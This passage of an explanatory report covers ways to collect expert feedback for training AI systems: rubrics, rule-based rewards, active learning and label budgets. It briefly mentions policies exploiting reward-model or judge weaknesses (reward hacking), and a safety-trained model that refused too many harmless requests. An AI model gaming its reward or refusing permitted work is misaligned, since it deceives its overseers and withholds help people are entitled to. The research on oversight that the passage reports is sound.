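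The poor result for written reasons may be compatible with Ye and Benton's success with critiques. The contractors had almost no guidance on what to write, and their reasons averaged only about 100 words. The format was also harder, since the model had to compare two answers in prose. In addition, the RewardBench scores in *HelpSteer2-Preference* don't show how well a reward model works when a policy trains against it. Brief, unstructured comments are probably not very useful as training text, but this result is only weak evidence about careful ones.

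Another option is to train the policy on the comments directly, without turning them into scores. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, train a model to produce each answer given the question and the feedback that the answer received. Afterwards, a user asks a question and supplies the feedback they would like to be able to give. The trained model should then follow

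π(answer | question, feedback) ∝ π₀(answer | question) × P(feedback | question, answer)

Suppose the original model explains when to see a doctor in 10% of its answers. The physician would write the comment "clear about when to see a doctor" on roughly 80% of those answers and, through carelessness, on roughly 5% of the rest. With that comment as the target, the share of answers that include the explanation should rise to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045) = 64%. Luo and colleagues report that their method matches or beats strong score-based methods. It still needs many answers with comments, and the formula does not correct for the physician's careless comments.

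Demonstrations can be worth the extra time when the expert knows exactly what she wants, as with DITTO's emails.

### From a criterion to a reward

Suppose the physician complains that an answer recommends too large a dose. To turn her complaint into a rubric, the developer has to write down what the right dose is, decide how much it matters, and have a model check each new answer for it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward as

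reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but it is safer to start with about 150. The table scores two invented answers on a slightly shortened version of their rubric. Answer A gives only "about 150 mEq". Answer B explains everything well but recommends 500 mEq.

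| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the full requirement correctly | Essential, 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | Essential, 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | Important, 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | Important, 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important, 0.7 | No | Yes |
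| Notes that the acidosis is severe | Optional, 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | Pitfall, 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | 1.0 / 5.3 = **0.19** | 4.3 / 5.3 = **0.81** |

Training on these rewards would favour the answer with the dangerous dose. Each weight looks reasonable on its own, but six minor strengths together outweigh one serious fault. The dose criterion would need a weight above 4.3 for A to score higher. A developer could instead give a reward of zero to any answer that fails a critical criterion.

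Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This did best overall, perhaps because the judge can give a low score to an otherwise good answer that gets a dose wrong. But a developer can't easily see how the judge arrived at its score.

They phrase pitfalls positively, so that avoiding one earns points. Other rubrics give faults a negative weight, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the size of that weight to the score when an answer avoids the fault. Under the earlier earache rubric (+5 for warning signs, +3 for when to see a doctor, −4 for mentioning a frightening cause without saying it is rare), an answer with no useful content still gets 4 / 12 = 0.33 for avoiding the fault.

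A rubric's scores are only as accurate as the judgements of whether an answer meets each criterion. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates criteria that a program can check from those that require understanding language. A program could check whether the answer contains a dose near 150 mEq, but a model would have to judge whether the explanation makes sense.

Models can be far too lenient in that role. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes 14 models that checked feedback on faulty computer programs. Most accepted over 96% of the correct feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. A judge that lenient would mark as met more than three-quarters of the criteria that an answer had failed. Medical criteria may be easier to check, and newer models may be stricter. The physician should still spend most of her checking time on criteria that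 the judge marked as met.

### Who should write the rubric?

HealthBench's physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten per conversation, with weights from −10 to +10. If each criterion took a minute, writing rubrics for 100 questions would take the physician about 16 hours, roughly as long as her 100 grades. Unlike a grade, which applies to one answer, a rubric can be used to score any number of answers to the same question.

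Human-written rubrics are scarce, so Gunjal and colleagues had models write most of theirs from reference answers. To compare the model-written rubrics with human-written ones, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no further guidance | 23.9% |
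| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics by a model, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by a model, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by physicians and rubrics written by a model with a reference answer did about equally well, as the one-point gap between them could easily be chance. Rubrics the model wrote without seeing the reference answer were hardly better than giving the judge that answer directly. A physician might therefore save time by writing or approving a good answer and letting a model turn it into criteria. She would have to read the criteria, because the policy would be rewarded for repeating any mistake in her answer.

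The experiment favours rubrics because the test scored answers against physicians' rubrics, and so measured success in the same way as the training. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in both, so a policy that had learned to exploit its leniency would have done well on the test too. In a separate experiment, rubrics also improved accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7% relative to training on a judge's unguided scores. This result is more convincing because the test had known answers.

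The importance labels made little difference. Models trained without them scored 38.8%, against 37.2% with them. Using only the essential criteria, however, lowered the score to 34.9%. Listing the right criteria seems more important than weighting them precisely.

Generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question. This is a problem for a physician who wants her criteria to cover questions she has never seen. She could try something in between, such as one rubric for all questions about ear pain. A model trained on specific rubrics may also apply what it learned to new questions. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), Mehta and colleagues trained models of 4 to 235 billion parameters on expert-written criteria for complex instructions, and the gains extended to new tests in which models carry out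 tasks.

### Instructions and time

Experts need instructions even when they know their subject. When Mu and colleagues' annotators ranked answers to users who had mentioned self-harm, some favoured answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help users in other countries. Nobody had told the annotators that users could be anywhere.

A model trained on expert labels also learns from the instructions the labellers followed. The contractors for *HelpSteer2-Preference* had to prioritise following the user's request, then correctness, formatting and clarity. If two answers were otherwise tied, the contractors had to prefer the shorter one. A reward model trained on such labels may learn to favour short answers because of the tie-breaking rule, regardless of the contractors' own preferences.

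Clearer wording probably does little to reduce disagreement between experts. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed more about criteria that called for a value judgement than about factual ones, but differences in wording and length explained only 1.2% of the variation in disagreement.

None of these experiments varied how long people spent on each label, so a developer has to run a pilot to find out how much time is enough. The physician could grade 20 answers at her normal speed, then review them the next day without a time limit. If she changes only one or two verdicts, ten minutes is enough, and perhaps five would be too.

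### When the criteria change

For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues asked nine experienced developers to evaluate a model that picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets. Each developer had up to 40 minutes to choose criteria, grade outputs as good or bad, and see how well automatic checks matched their grades.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of mistakes, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two had required every item to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were. The study's term for both changes is "criteria drift". Grading requires criteria, but participants had to do some grading to find out what theirs were.

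One developer twice gave an output a bad grade purely to be consistent with earlier grades. Labels can therefore look reliable even after the labeller has changed their mind.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because people adapt them to the outputs they see. Their single short session with nine software developers can't establish this for physicians, who share training and clinical guidelines. But a physician who has never graded a chatbot will probably see faults that her training didn't prepare her for.

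Suppose that after 50 grades she decides that any answer mentioning a brain tumour must also say how rare it is. If a fifth of the answers mention one, about 10 of her first 50 grades may reflect a standard she no longer holds. Nothing in the data marks them as outdated, so a reward model would learn a mixture of the two standards. Her test labels would also mix the two, so a model that followed her new standard perfectly would appear to make mistakes.

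One participant in the study wanted the tool to make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. The physician could do the same, then write her criteria and regrade those 20. Recording a separate verdict for each criterion also helps. If she changes her mind about tumours, she has to recheck only the answers that mention one, and her other verdicts remain valid. She should revisit the criteria whenever training has changed the policy's answers.

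### What to do with split verdicts

HealthBench physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of cases, so the physicians did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. HealthBench's own report puts agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%, which is lower than the 77.5% implied here, probably because its measure is less affected by the many easy passes. GPT-4.1, HealthBench's grader, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

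The simplest response to disagreement is to discard the disputed cases. For each pair of answers, *HelpSteer2-Preference* kept the three most similar judgements, then dropped the pair if even those were far apart or averaged out to no preference. This removed about 30% of the pairs and raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.878, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of that rise follows automatically from removing the judgements that disagreed. The cleaned data may well train a better reward model, but it contains few close calls, so testing on it would make any model look better than it is.

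A developer can also keep both sides of a split in the training data. If one physician prefers answer a and another prefers b, the developer can count the pair twice in the Bradley–Terry loss, once with each answer as the winner. The loss is then lowest when both answers get the same score. With a 2–1 split in favour of a, it is lowest when a scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69 higher, which means a 67% chance that a physician prefers a. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping such splits in test sets too, so that developers can distinguish a wrong answer from one that a minority of physicians would support.

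Most HealthBench cases had only two graders, so there was no majority when they disagreed. Before paying for a third, it's worth asking the two why they disagreed. If the question left out the patient's age, the developer can add it. If one physician overlooked something, she can correct her verdict. If they differ on how much risk a patient should take, a third opinion won't settle it, and the developer has to decide whose standard the model should follow.

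### Principles or examples?

An expert could also write general principles and let a model apply them. The best-known example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model uses a written list of principles to compare answers, and its judgements replace many human labels.

Principles can resolve ambiguities that examples sometimes can't. In the earlier example, 100,000 labels failed to show whether the physician wanted to refer patients with a warning sign or patients in severe pain, because the two always occurred together. One sentence from the physician would settle it: "Refer anyone with a warning sign, even if nothing hurts." Colleagues can also read a principle and object to it, and changing it takes minutes, while changing labelling instructions may mean relabelling a whole dataset.

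The usual reply is that principles leave too much open to interpretation. Mu and colleagues complain that guidelines such as "choose the response that is less harmful" let the model decide what counts as harmful. Even a specific rule can be ambiguous. All nine developers in Shankar and colleagues' study had a rule against hashtags in the output. For a tweet containing #Nike, one developer wanted the model to leave Nike out, and another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. The same automatic check satisfied only the second developer. The first had worked out what the rule meant only after grading several outputs.

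OpenAI's rule-based rewards combined the two approaches. Mu and colleagues broke their policy into simple statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". Rules then said which combinations were ideal, acceptable or unacceptable for each type of request. A language model estimated the probability φᵢ that each statement was true, and the policy trained on

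total reward = r + Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ

where r comes from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness. The team fitted the weights wᵢ to the made-to-order answers described above, whose correct ranking followed from the rules.

The researchers used the human examples to check that the grading model applied the statements correctly. They marked which statements were true of each of 518 answers, and revised the grading prompts by hand until the model's labels matched theirs. The largest grading model was right 93.6% of the time and the smallest only 43.8%, so how well the same written rules work can depend on which model applies them.

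The team measured the result with an F1 score, which is high only if a model is both safe and useful. Rule-based rewards scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety labels and 95.8 for training on helpfulness alone. The model trained on human safety labels was about as safe as the one trained with rules, but it refused too many harmless requests. The task suited rules unusually well, because the policy was already written and much of it concerned how to phrase a refusal. Good medical advice is harder to break down into statements that are simply true or false.

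For the physician, the principle about warning signs would be a good start, but a model might not be able to infer from it whether she counts a numb cheek or ringing in the ears as a warning sign. She could label a few such cases, add her decisions to the principle, and use other borderline cases to check whether the model now applies it as she would.

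## How does interactive labelling differ from collecting feedback at scale?

When the physician uses borderline cases to refine a principle, she is already doing interactive labelling. The system shows her a case or asks a question, her answer changes the system, and the next question depends on what she said. In collection at scale, developers choose the cases first, send them to many people, and train on the answers afterwards.

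A loop can save an expert a lot of work. Suppose the physician sends patients to a doctor once an earache has lasted a certain number of days, and the developer knows only that the number is between 1 and 16. The first question might be about a patient whose ear has hurt for 8 days. If the physician would refer that patient, the number is 8 or less, and the next question can be about 4 days. Each answer halves the range, so four questions are enough. A developer who wrote all the questions in advance would need 15, one for each day from 1 to 15, to be sure of finding the number.

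The table gives the usual differences between the two approaches.

| | Interactive labelling | Collection at scale |
|---|---|---|
| Who labels | One person or a few, often the people whose judgement the system should follow | Dozens or hundreds of paid workers with written instructions |
| When developers choose the cases | During training, after each answer or small batch | Mostly before labelling starts |
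| What feedback the labeller gets | The system's next question or output, which gives some idea of what it has learned | Corrections from a supervisor, but usually nothing about the model |
| How developers check quality | They repeat earlier questions and have the expert inspect the system's behaviour | They compare several people's labels for the same case and mix in cases with known answers |
| What typically goes wrong | An early mistake leads to the wrong later questions, and training waits for a busy person | Many labels cover nearly the same case, and a flaw in the instructions affects all of them |

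Some projects combine the two, including the one that made the loop well known, in which paid contractors answered the questions.

### A backflip from an hour of feedback

Training a system in a loop with a person predates chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) mentions earlier systems such as TAMER, which learned a reward function from a person's feedback but only on simple tasks. Other systems learned only while a person was watching, which is impractical for a video game that takes thousands of hours of practice.

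The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, solved this with a reward model, as in RLHF, but ran all the steps at the same time. While the policy practises, the software picks pairs of one- to two-second clips from its practice. A person says that one clip is better, that they are equally good, or that she can't compare them. Meanwhile, the reward model keeps training on all the comparisons so far.

The contractors took three to five seconds per comparison and spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task. From this feedback, the policies learned most of a set of standard video games and simulated robot tasks, though people had given feedback on less than 1% of what the policies did. The team also taught simulated robots new behaviours, such as a backflip, with about an hour of feedback. At the contractors' pace, an hour allows 720 to 1,200 comparisons, while the physician grades six answers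 in that time. The backflip therefore shows how much a loop can do with quick labels, but gives little evidence of what it can do with a hundred slow ones.

Christiano and colleagues also found that collecting comparisons during training improved results and kept the policy from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. This fits Ye and Benton's later finding that a reward model needs fresh labels as the policy changes.

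The team allowed for human error by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability is therefore 0.9 × σ(difference in scores) + 0.05, which stays between 5% and 95%. An answer that contradicts the reward model can add at most −ln 0.05 = 3.0 to the loss, whereas under the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula it adds about 10 when the scores differ by 10. A single mistake by the physician would therefore affect the reward model less, though the model would still learn any mistake she made consistently.

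### How the system chooses a question

Active learning needs a measure of how useful a label would be. A simple one is predictive entropy, which for a comparison is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability that the physician prefers the first answer. If p is 50% for one pair of answers and 90% for another, the entropies are 1 bit and 0.47 bits, so the system would ask about the first pair.

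But a prediction of 50% can mean that the physician's preference is unknown, or that she has hardly any preference. To tell these apart, developers can train several copies of the reward model, which will differ a little, and check whether their predictions disagree. In the table, the first copy has learned to refer patients with a warning sign, and the second has learned to refer patients in severe pain.

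| | Two nearly identical answers about a cough | Weakness in the face, no pain: "see a doctor" or "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| First copy's prediction for the first answer | 50% | 95% |
| Second copy's prediction | 50% | 5% |
| Average prediction | 50% | 50% |
| Predictive entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Uncertainty that a label can remove | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |

The last row comes from a formula used by Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*:

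removable uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average of H(each copy's prediction)

For the patient with facial weakness, this is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71, and the expert's answer would show which copy was right. For the cough, both copies already predict that she is equally likely to choose either option, so her answer wouldn't help show which copy was right.

This measure depends on the copies disagreeing. If all of them had learned to refer only patients in severe pain, they would agree that the patient with facial weakness should wait. The removable uncertainty would be close to zero, so the system would never ask the expert about that patient, even though that label matters most. Copies that start from the same pretrained model may well share such mistakes. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs on which their copies' predictions varied most, and found that this made the results worse on some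 tasks.

### Looking for confident mistakes

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, deliberately ask about pairs where the model is confident. Their method trains a policy with direct preference optimisation, so the policy also acts as an implicit reward model. In each round, it first looks for prompts to which the policy gives varied answers, using the entropy

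H(x) ≈ −(1/N) × [ln π(y₁|x) + … + ln π(y_N|x)]

where y₁ to y_N are answers sampled from the policy. For the prompts with the highest entropy, the policy writes pairs of answers, and the method selects the pairs whose implicit scores differ most. After someone has labelled these, training starts again from the original model with all the labels so far.

Muldrew and colleagues reason that a label that contradicts a confident prediction changes the model a lot. If two answers' scores differ by 3, the label has a weight of 0.95 in the update when it contradicts the prediction but only 0.05 when it agrees. A pair with equal scores has a weight of 0.5 either way. Confident pairs therefore have a higher average weight only if the model is wrong about more than half of them, which seems unlikely except early in training. They may instead help because two answers with very different scores are more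 likely to differ in a way a person can see.

In models with about a billion parameters, the method raised the win rate by 1–6% on average compared with random selection. GPT-4, rather than people, supplied the preferences and judged the results. In a check on 50 pairs, it gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time, while many human experts would be less consistent on close calls.

### Avoiding the same question twice

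Asking for one label at a time is slow, so most systems select a batch of cases. But the ten highest-scoring cases may all be versions of the same patient with facial weakness, in which case labelling the first would make the other nine labels redundant.

Melo and colleagues deal with this in a method called BAL-PM, which selects the comparison with the highest value of

removable uncertainty + β × variety of the selected prompts

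Variety is the entropy of the selected prompts, estimated from how far apart they lie in a language model's internal representation. It is higher when the prompts are spread out, so a prompt unlike those already selected gets a higher score. The method updates variety after every selection, even within a batch.

In tests, BAL-PM chose from about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit post summaries that people had made for an earlier study, and it saw each label only after selecting that comparison. To predict preferences equally well, it needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on new Reddit posts and 68% fewer on news articles, which it had not trained on. Without the variety term, selecting by removable uncertainty was no better than random on Reddit posts, and only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct.

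The pool contained only about 14,000 different prompts, so each appeared six to seven times on average. Part of the saving may therefore come from not asking about the same post again, which a developer could achieve with a much simpler rule. The team also measured only how well the reward model predicted preferences and did not train a policy against it.

### Correcting a model's labels

A language model can label the easy cases, which leaves the expert free to correct the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this in four steps:

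1. GPT-4o labels every comparison, following written instructions and a few examples.
2. A reward model trains on these labels.
3. The method ranks the comparisons by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. It reverses the labels at the very bottom without asking anyone, and people label the comparisons just above those.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, with each one counted several times, and on the labels from the upper part of the ranking. The process then repeats from step 3.

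The method relies on GPT-4o labelling most easy cases correctly. The reward model learns the general pattern from these cases, and labels that don't fit it are likely to be wrong.

Xu and colleagues used two existing collections of human preferences, and apparently took the "human" answers from their labels. On HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with an assistant, human labels for 6% of the comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy to 89.6%, from 74.7% for GPT-4o. On Reddit summaries, labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The team describes these results as comparable to labelling everything by hand. Labelling the same number of randomly selected cases improved accuracy much less.

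Policies trained on the resulting data did slightly better than policies trained on all the human labels. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge, their win rate against a model fine-tuned only on demonstrations was 58.1% on HH-RLHF, compared with 55.7% for full human labelling and 52.5% for random selection. On Reddit summaries, the win rates were closer together, at 62.3%, 60.2% and 59.8% respectively.

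The choice of cases explains less of this than it seems to. In one test, the team kept the targeted human labels but counted each only once and left in the doubtful GPT-4o labels. After five rounds, accuracy on HH-RLHF rose only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. The random baseline also kept GPT-4o's labels for every case that humans didn't label, so much of its disadvantage may come from the doubtful ones.

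The 88% accuracy on Reddit summaries is also suspiciously high. Melo and colleagues put agreement between labellers on such tasks at 60–75%. Even at 75% agreement, the earlier formula for independent mistakes gives a ceiling of about 85% on accuracy, so the higher score suggests that the test labels were cleaner than usual.

Labelling even a small percentage of a dataset can take a lot of work. If the Reddit collection was as large as the one used for BAL-PM, 7% of it is about 6,500 comparisons. At ten minutes each, they would take the physician more than 1,000 hours.

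### When a language model conducts the interview

Most of these methods can only collect judgements of particular outputs. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a language model interview people instead, a method they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 read the conversation so far and wrote the next question. Depending on the version of the method, it made up a case for the person to judge, asked a yes-or-no question, or asked an open-ended one.

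In the experiment, 388 people each spent five minutes on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 then used the transcript to predict each participant's verdicts on new cases. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, for the articles, labelled examples from a fixed pool.

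The interviews improved GPT-4's predictions on all three subjects, though for email addresses only the version with made-up cases had a statistically significant effect. Yes-or-no questions did better than written paragraphs on every subject, but the difference for stealing bread could be due to chance. For articles, open-ended questions clearly beat labelled examples, whether the system picked the examples at random or for variety. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph.

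The paragraphs participants wrote about email addresses seemed to make GPT-4's predictions slightly worse. One participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. The software developers in Shankar and colleagues' study similarly changed their criteria when they saw new outputs. An interviewer that makes up concrete cases can reveal such contradictions within minutes.

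GPT-4's questions were not always the most informative ones. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, let GPT-4 handle the wording and left the choice of question to a statistical model. GPT-4 first listed ten features that might matter in a news article, such as whether it discusses science. The statistical model then kept track of many possible sets of weights, θ, for these features and chose the question q with the highest expected information gain:

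EIG(q) = H(θ) − expected H(θ after the answer to q)

This is the removable uncertainty from the earlier table, calculated from the person's preferences rather than her answer. Each question offered two kinds of article, each described by two features. GPT-4 put these descriptions into plain language with examples.

About 40 real participants tried each version. When the statistical model made the predictions, its own questions worked better than comparisons chosen by GPT-4. Given the same answers, the statistical model also predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. Both studies used versions of GPT-4 that are now old, and newer models might generate better questions.

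An interview may be the most practical kind of loop for a physician with little time. She could answer "Would you refer a patient with weakness in the face but no pain?" in seconds, whereas grading a full answer to that patient takes ten minutes. But both studies were about ordinary people's preferences, which have no wrong answers. A medical interview would also need an interviewer that can identify which cases are dangerous. Li and colleagues leave medical decisions to future work.

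### Demonstrations first, comparisons afterwards

In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) says that each comparison provides little information, which is an important limitation for robots because collecting answers from people is expensive. Demonstrations may be inaccurate, though, because people find it hard to steer a robot arm. People also don't always want a robot to copy them. For example, they prefer an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they do.

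Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, therefore use demonstrations to get a rough idea of what the person wants, and comparisons to refine it. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and a demonstration makes a set of weights w more probable according to

P(w | demonstration) ∝ e^(β × w · Φ(demonstration))

where Φ lists the demonstration's features and β says how skilled the person is. Suppose w is either (1, 0), which rewards only speed, or (0, 1), which rewards only keeping clear of obstacles. If the demonstration scores 0.2 for speed and 0.8 for clearance, and β is 2, the second possibility becomes 77% likely before the person has compared anything.

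The system, DemPref, then generates two new movements and asks the person to rank them together with her demonstration. If she prefers one of the new movements, it replaces the demonstration in the next question. Every question therefore includes at least one option reasonably close to what she wants.

In simulation, DemPref learned more efficiently than a standard method that started without demonstrations. Fifteen people then each spent about 30 minutes teaching a real robot arm to reach for a target, and they rated DemPref as more successful than a method that used demonstrations alone. The study with people therefore shows that adding comparisons to demonstrations helps, but the evidence that demonstrations reduce the number of comparisons needed comes from simulated answers.

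DemPref's way of choosing questions has a weakness. It looks for the pair of movements that maximises the smaller of

average of [1 − P(first preferred)] and average of [1 − P(second preferred)]

where the averages are over the possible weights. With Bradley–Terry probabilities, these two numbers add up to 1, so the smaller one can't exceed 0.5. Two identical movements reach that maximum, though the answer would be worthless. A follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), reports that this rule can produce questions that people find hard to answer, and switches to information gain, which also takes into account how confidently the person can answer.

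### When is the loop worth the trouble?

The gains over random selection are often small. Li and colleagues cite a study in which it made little difference whether the examples in a prompt were chosen at random, for uncertainty or for variety, and they found the same in their own exploratory tests with simulated users. Ye and Benton likewise found no benefit from choosing which outputs their expert should comment on. The savings were larger with BAL-PM, RLTHF and the online method of Asghari and colleagues, but those projects had thousands of labels. A system that has seen only 20 of the physician's labels can't estimate its own uncertainty well, so she may do better by choosing some of the cases herself.

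Labels chosen for one model may also be less useful for the next. Suppose the loop uses 40 of the physician's 100 labels on facial weakness because the current model's predictions about it are uncertain. A newer model might handle facial weakness well from the start but make uncertain predictions about infants, for whom there are hardly any labels. Developers replace models far more often than they can ask a physician to start again. They could choose perhaps 30 of the 100 cases at random and either train on them, to give the next model somewhat broader coverage, or set them aside for testing.

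With only one expert, nobody else's answers can cancel out her mistakes. If three labellers are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, a majority of them is wrong only 2.8% of the time. A loop can make a single mistake worse, because the system uses each answer to choose later questions. In the earache example, suppose the physician refers patients from day 6, but on the first question she misreads 8 days as 3 and says she would not refer the patient. The system then asks only about longer earaches, and after three correct answers it settles on day 9. It would wrongly tell patients whose ears have hurt for six to eight days to wait. If she had answered all 15 questions, her "no" on day 8 would have stood out between a "yes" on day 7 and another on day 9. The developer could catch the mistake by asking one more question, about day 7, before accepting the result.

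Finally, interactive labelling makes the expert wait while the model retrains. If retraining takes half an hour and happens after every answer, 100 labels add about 50 hours of waiting to the physician's 17 hours of work. Choosing the questions can also be slow, so *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) proposes generating several at once, which people can answer in parallel. With four batches of 25, the physician would wait only three times, for an hour and a half in total. Large batches may lose little accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that labelling in several rounds improved accuracy by up to 4.2% over labelling the same number of cases at once, but smaller batches brought no clear further benefit, and they recommend about two rounds.

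Researchers can even choose informative questions without a loop. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) calculate in advance what share of the labels each question should get, using only the features of the possible answers. Suppose that 99 of 100 questions provide the same information and only the remaining one provides information about children's doses. Random selection would give that question about 1% of the labels. In the simplest version of this example, their method would give it half, the share π that maximises π × (1 − π).

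The calculation assumes that a person who answers the same question many times makes independent mistakes each time, but the physician would remember her first answer. The developer would instead have to write more questions about children's doses, which is possible before any labelling.

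## Should a budget buy a few careful labels or many cheap ones?

A developer who chooses the questions well still has to decide how much to spend on each answer. Suppose an AI system updates a hospital's dosing software, and a reviewer has to check the new code for mistakes that could harm patients. A good engineer could probably find such a mistake in a few days. But if the system submits hundreds of changes a week, the developer has to limit the time for each review, and mistakes that take longer to find will get through.

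In cases like this, the main difficulty in supervising an AI system is cost, because people could judge any one output well but can't afford to judge them all that way. The fewer judgements training needs, the more a developer can spend on each. If more capable models learn from fewer labels, the best strategy may be to buy far fewer labels than developers usually do and pay far more for each.

A developer with $2 million who needs a million labels can pay $2 for each, which buys a few minutes of a low-paid worker's time. If 1,000 labels are enough, the developer can pay $2,000 for each, which buys about ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time at $200 an hour. Careful labelling also takes longer. If a hundred engineers spent five days on each label, they would need 50 working days to finish all 1,000, at a cost of $8 million at the same hourly rate. That delay might be acceptable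 for a fixed dataset, but it's a problem if training has to wait for labels on the policy's latest outputs.

### Weak labels first, good labels afterwards

A developer can also buy a mix of careful and cheap labels. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested how to split a budget between the two. They treat oversight as a problem of cost, an idea they credit to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris.

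The experiments used standard language tests converted into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed answer about a social situation was right. The good labels were the tests' own answers. The weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small model trained on the same task. A larger pretrained model, Llama-3 8B, was fine-tuned first on weak labels and then on good labels for different questions.

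The prices are made up, with an expert label set at $1 and a weak one at $0.10. A budget of $257 is therefore enough to buy 257 expert labels, whatever an expert really charges. The table gives the best way to spend each budget, averaged over three of the tests. The numbers of labels are approximate because Mallen and Belrose round the share of weak labels to the nearest tenth.

| Budget | Best share of weak labels | What the budget buys | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt |
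|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 170 weak | 60% | 63% |
| $65 | 100% | 650 weak | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 1,220 weak, 135 good | 77% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 420 weak, 980 good | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 4,097 good | 87% | 88% |

Mallen and Belrose distinguish three regimes. In the quantity-dominant regime, here up to $65, the developer can't afford enough good labels to train the model, so it is best to buy only weak ones. In the quality-dominant regime, at the largest budget, the developer can afford to train the model on good labels alone. In the mixed regime between them, the model learns roughly what the task is from many weak labels, and a smaller number of good ones correct what it learned.

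The table shows shares of labels, not of money. With a budget of $257, nine labels in ten are weak, but about half of the money is spent on good ones. With $1,025, only about 4% of the money is spent on weak labels, so the developer could skip them without losing much. The physician's 100 grades correspond to a budget of $100, between the second and third rows. On tasks like these, a developer with that budget would probably do best to spend at least half of it on weak labels.

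### When is a weak label good value?

A rough calculation helps to show when cheap labels are worth buying. If a labeller gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question on a random share ε of cases, any real difference between two groups of cases shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε in the labels. The number of labels needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size. So, for questions where yes and no are about equally common,

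value of a weak label ≈ (1 − 2ε)² × value of a correct label

A labeller who is right 70% of the time has an error rate ε of 0.3, so (1 − 2ε)² = 0.4² = 0.16, and about six of their labels (1/0.16 = 6.25) are needed to replace one correct label. If a correct label costs $1, the weak labels that replace it cost about $0.63 in total when each is a tenth of the price, which saves money, but about $3.13 when each is half the price.

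The experiment roughly fits this. When Mallen and Belrose raised the price of a weak label to $0.50, the best strategy for a $1,025 budget used no weak labels. With a $257 budget, the best accuracy from plain fine-tuning was 63%, compared with 77% when weak labels cost $0.10. Buying only good labels was an option at both prices, so it can't have scored above 63% with the smaller budget, and buying weak labels at $0.10 gained at least 14 points over it.

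The calculation assumes that mistakes are random, in which case enough weak labels would eventually give a perfect model. But a small model tends to make the same mistake on similar questions, and buying more of its labels repeats the mistake. Mallen and Belrose also tried weak labels at one cent each. In a version of the method that encouraged confident predictions, 6,500 weak labels for $65 gave 75% accuracy, and spending four times as much gave only 76%. Even with weak labels at one cent each, the best use of $4,097 was to buy only good labels.

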